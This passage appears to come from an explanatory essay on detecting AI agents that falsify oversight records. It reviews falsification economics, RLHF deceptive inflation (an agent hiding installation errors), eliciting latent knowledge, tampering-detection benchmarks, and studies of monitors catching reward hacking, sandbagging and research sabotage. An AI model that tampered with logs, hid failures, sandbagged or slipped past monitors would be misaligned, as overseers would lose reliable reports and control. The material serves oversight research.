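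The second check must also make its mistakes independently of the first. If two programs both read the environment label, a wrong label would make both wrong, even if the agent could alter neither program. The network gateway's record of customer connections would be a better second source. However, adding a second check with these error rates fails another 43 safe requests.

These calculations require the overseer to know how often the agent tampers. An overseer who trusted the records would estimate the risk at 0.6% when it was 8.7%. An overseer who saw a 10% chance that the agent tampers in this way should raise the estimate to about 1.5%. The company could measure the risk by picking 100 passed requests at random and inspecting the databases before deletion. It would find about nine unsafe requests on average if the agent was tampering at this rate, and usually none or one if it was not.

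### When falsifying costs something

The 80% in the example is fixed, but a real agent might tamper more or less depending on how hard tampering is and what the overseer demands. Economists have studied this since at least the 1980s. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers a contract between someone whose income is certain and someone whose income is uncertain and who wants to share the risk. The second person can falsify the income that the first one sees, at a cost.

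Among contracts that never make falsifying worthwhile, the best one is flat over the lowest incomes and then rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of income. The gentle slope limits what anyone can gain by misreporting. Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract overall may involve some falsification.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, reach a similar conclusion about tests. One of their examples is the defeat device, software that reduces a car's emissions only while someone is testing it. In their model, a decision-maker wants to approve anything whose quality *s* is at least 0. The agent always wants approval, which is worth 1 to it, and it knows how the test works. It can secretly make quality *s* look like quality *t* at a cost of

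γ*c*(*t* | *s*)

where *c* increases with the distance between *s* and *t*, and γ sets how expensive falsifying is in general.

The best test allows for falsification by setting a higher standard than the decision-maker needs. In one of their illustrations, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, and *c* is (*t* − *s*) / (1 + *t* − *s*) for upward changes. If γ is 2, making a quality of 0 look like 1 has a cost of 1, which equals the value of approval to the agent. The designer therefore sets the standard at 1. An agent with a quality of −0.5 would face a cost of 1.2 to reach it and does not try, while one with a quality of 0.5 reaches it at a cost of 0.67 and gets approved. The decision-maker approves exactly the right cases, even though some of the records are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best tests depend on it.

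When falsifying is cheaper, even the best test makes mistakes. The table gives the results for the same illustration.

| γ | Standard | Chance of approval if quality is 0 or more | Chance of approval if quality is just below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2, the highest possible | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2, the highest possible | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | No test is informative | 0% | 0% |

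The test is designed to approve some bad cases. When γ is 1.3, an agent just below the requirement would lose 0.87 by falsifying its record to look perfect, but gain 1 from certain approval, for a net gain of 0.13. Giving its honest record a 13% chance of approval removes the reason to falsify. If agents lose nothing by falsifying, the decision-maker can rely only on what was known beforehand, and rejects every case because average quality is below zero.

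The deletion company could apply this by requiring 45 days without customer activity when 30 would be safe. But an agent with write access can enter 45 as easily as 30, so the higher standard wouldn't help. For most digital records, γ is close to zero unless the company restricts access or penalises tampering. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if falsifying takes no effort and carries no penalty, a test can be informative only if it can detect falsification.

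Productive falsification also seems a poor idea for AI agents. The model includes the cost of falsifying but leaves out its effect on the agent's later behaviour. An agent that gets approval by falsifying safe requests may learn to falsify others. Having a person check the honest requests that fall between 30 and 45 days would be better.

### Training on a partial view

Training can teach an agent to exploit what an overseer cannot see, even if the agent does not calculate costs and benefits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people comparing examples of an agent's work, and earlier theory assumed that they see everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people see only part of it.

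Let *G* be the true value of what the agent did, and *G*ₒ the value a person expects after seeing the record. Ordinary training on the person's choices teaches the agent to increase *G*ₒ. The person can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)

underestimation error = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent with a reference, usually an agent that is optimal under *G*:

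- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent causes more overestimation on average than the reference and also looks better to the person.
- **Overjustification:** the agent causes less underestimation on average but achieves less true value.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same record, at least one of these must occur when training favours an agent that is not truly optimal over one that is.

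In the main example, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent added the command. If it fails with the errors hidden, the log contains nothing about the software, and the person reading it cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure will value that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the failure therefore looks much better to that person than showing it, although it is worse, and training will favour hiding. The same is true whenever the person puts the chance of a hidden failure below five-sixths, or about 83%.

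Greater suspicion can cause the opposite failure. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the person would rather not read. If the person doubts that a missing message means success, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

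The failures disappear if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, just as an overseer who knows the tampering rate can correctly calculate an 8.7% risk. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge and reasoning unrealistic. They also tried giving the training method information about what the person could see and believe. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simple tests where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the feedback could not show how much the person minded hidden errors, because successful installations looked identical with and without the hiding command.

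Their analysis leaves out agents that directly change what the person sees, for example by falsely reporting that an investment has grown. An agent that can edit its own log has more ways to look successful than the agents in these proofs.

### Asking a model what it knows

An agent that has falsified a record may well know the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) base a research problem on this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway.

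To predict the false video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such facts. The obvious approach is to add a part called a reporter, train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that the reporter also answers harder questions honestly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the video. Both give the same answers to questions that people get right, so training on those questions cannot distinguish them. When the camera shows a fake diamond, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

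More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against a system that is looking for ways to deceive people.

### Detecting altered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a narrower version of the problem experimentally. Each example has several measurements of whether the same outcome occurred. In the trusted data, which are simple cases that people understand, the measurements are always right. The untrusted data are more varied, and sometimes every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector has to distinguish these fake successes from real ones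 without seeing the true answers for the untrusted data.

Multiple measurements help because failed tampering can leave evidence. In the earlier example, where the agent alters two checks separately, about 31 unsafe requests and 86 safe ones out of 1,000 would pass one check and fail the other. A request on which the checks disagree would therefore have a 26% chance of being unsafe. If one trick altered both checks, only about 2 unsafe requests would produce a disagreement, and that chance would be about 2%.

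Roger and colleagues began with language models trained to predict the measurements, then tried to extract the truth from the models' internal activity. Most of their methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate untrusted cases where measurements disagree from trusted cases. It leaves out untrusted cases where the measurements agree, because some of those may be fake successes.
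- Dirtiness probing separates trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted data, on the theory that fake successes will look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains the probe on trusted data. The probe then has to rely on something else, which might be the truth.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself. It leaves out untrusted cases with a negative measurement when teaching the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, to discourage it from basing that prediction on signs of tampering.

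They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table also gives an AUROC for the starting model's predictions of individual measurements.

| Dataset | Fact to judge | Measurements | Predicting measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
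| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after some code runs | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really makes a required profit | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 0.92 | Probing for tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three features that a rewritten text should then have | 0.84 | Probing for tampering beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
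| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of test cases | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a detector trained with the true answers. Roger and colleagues describe the best methods on the diamond dataset as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. In the stories, some probes trained on trusted data did worse than guessing, so the pattern they had learned from simple cases was misleading in harder ones.

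The methods failed on the program dataset, the one that most resembles what companies need today. The failure may partly reflect the dataset, since even a model trained on the true answers did poorly there. None of the datasets contained an agent that was trying to escape detection. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples and left the study of agents that learn to evade the detector to future work.

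### Limits on eliciting knowledge

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since made the worry about human simulators precise. It defines an honest answer as the value the system itself considers most probable, whether or not it is true. It compares honest systems with evaluation simulators, which give the answer the evaluator would consider most probable.

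If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, then a system must be an evaluation simulator to do as well as possible in training and keep doing so when conditions change. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. For example, an engineer might label thousands of programs correctly, but a model trained on those labels could learn either which programs are correct or which ones the engineer would call correct. These two models would give different answers only on programs with faults the engineer would miss.

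The second result shows that honesty is not guaranteed, not that dishonesty is likely. It also assumes that training does not favour any of the systems that behave equally well. A method that examined a model's internal activity, or otherwise favoured honest reporters, could avoid the result. Friedl and colleagues suggest research of this kind.

Some methods try to avoid the evaluator's mistakes by using less human judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general assistant. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model must then generalise beyond any evaluator it was trained under, which is where honest reporters and simulators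 would differ.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that unsupervised elicitation methods have looked better than they are because the test data were too convenient: truth was the most prominent feature, the training examples were balanced, and every question had a clear answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties. None of the standard methods they tested did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

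Oversight records probably lack all of these properties. Whether a request looks approved may be a more prominent feature than whether anyone approved it, and tampering may be rare. Some questions may have no clear answer, such as whether a manager knew enough for an approval to count.

### How well reviewers do now

Overseers mostly rely on a simpler method, in which a person or a language model reads the agent's transcript. Hamin and Edelman explain that the tool that CAISI used to search for cheating sends each transcript to three reviewer models and combines their confidence scores. One reviewer can catch what another misses, but they all read the same transcript, so a convincing false entry may mislead all three.

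In 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset for measuring how well such reviewers work. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. The best monitors scored an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, they caught 80 to 90% of the bad ones.

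A monitor with those figures would still raise many false alarms where misconduct is rare. If 1% of runs were bad, and the monitor caught 85% of them while flagging 5% of the rest, only about one in seven flagged runs would be bad.

The dataset is also easier than real oversight in some ways. METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking but no natural sandbagging, so it instructed models to sandbag and had another model remove references to the instructions from their written reasoning. METR warns that the prompted cases are often obvious and that the natural ones are few and lack variety. It adds that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript, and it regards good results on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The labels describe how agents behaved on their tasks, so the scores do not measure whether a monitor could recognise a forged transcript.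 METR acknowledged this weakness in its own review of the Hugging Face incident.

Reviewers do much worse when the misconduct is subtle, even with accurate logs. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert carry out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeat them while trying to produce a wrong main conclusion. This gave 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The expert stood in for a future AI saboteur and could bias the design, code, analysis or final report.

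Twenty-five human auditors completed 104 audits. They had the report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands, and they could use AI assistants and run new experiments. After 90 minutes on each record, their AUROC was 0.59, which was not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified the method of sabotage in 17% of the cases where they could have.

The strongest AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the methods, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and fully identified 26%. The study was too small to establish a difference between the AI and human auditors with confidence.

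Auditors who found one act of sabotage could still miss others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major act and the fifth partly identified it, but none of them found either of the other two major acts. Human auditors' average score for identifying sabotage, with half credit for partial answers, was 22% for single audits. It rose to 47% when Shenoy and colleagues used the best answer from all the audits of each record. In practice, though, someone would have to work out which of the conflicting answers was right.

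The expert who planned the sabotage had the unrealistic advantage of already knowing the honest result. But the auditors also had advantages that a real overseer might lack, since they knew that half the records were sabotaged and could trust the logs. Shenoy and colleagues estimate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the audits that the human auditors flagged at a 50% threshold would involve real sabotage. With so many false alarms, an overseer could not sensibly reject every flagged project, but could use the flags to choose which experiments someone else should repeat from the beginning.
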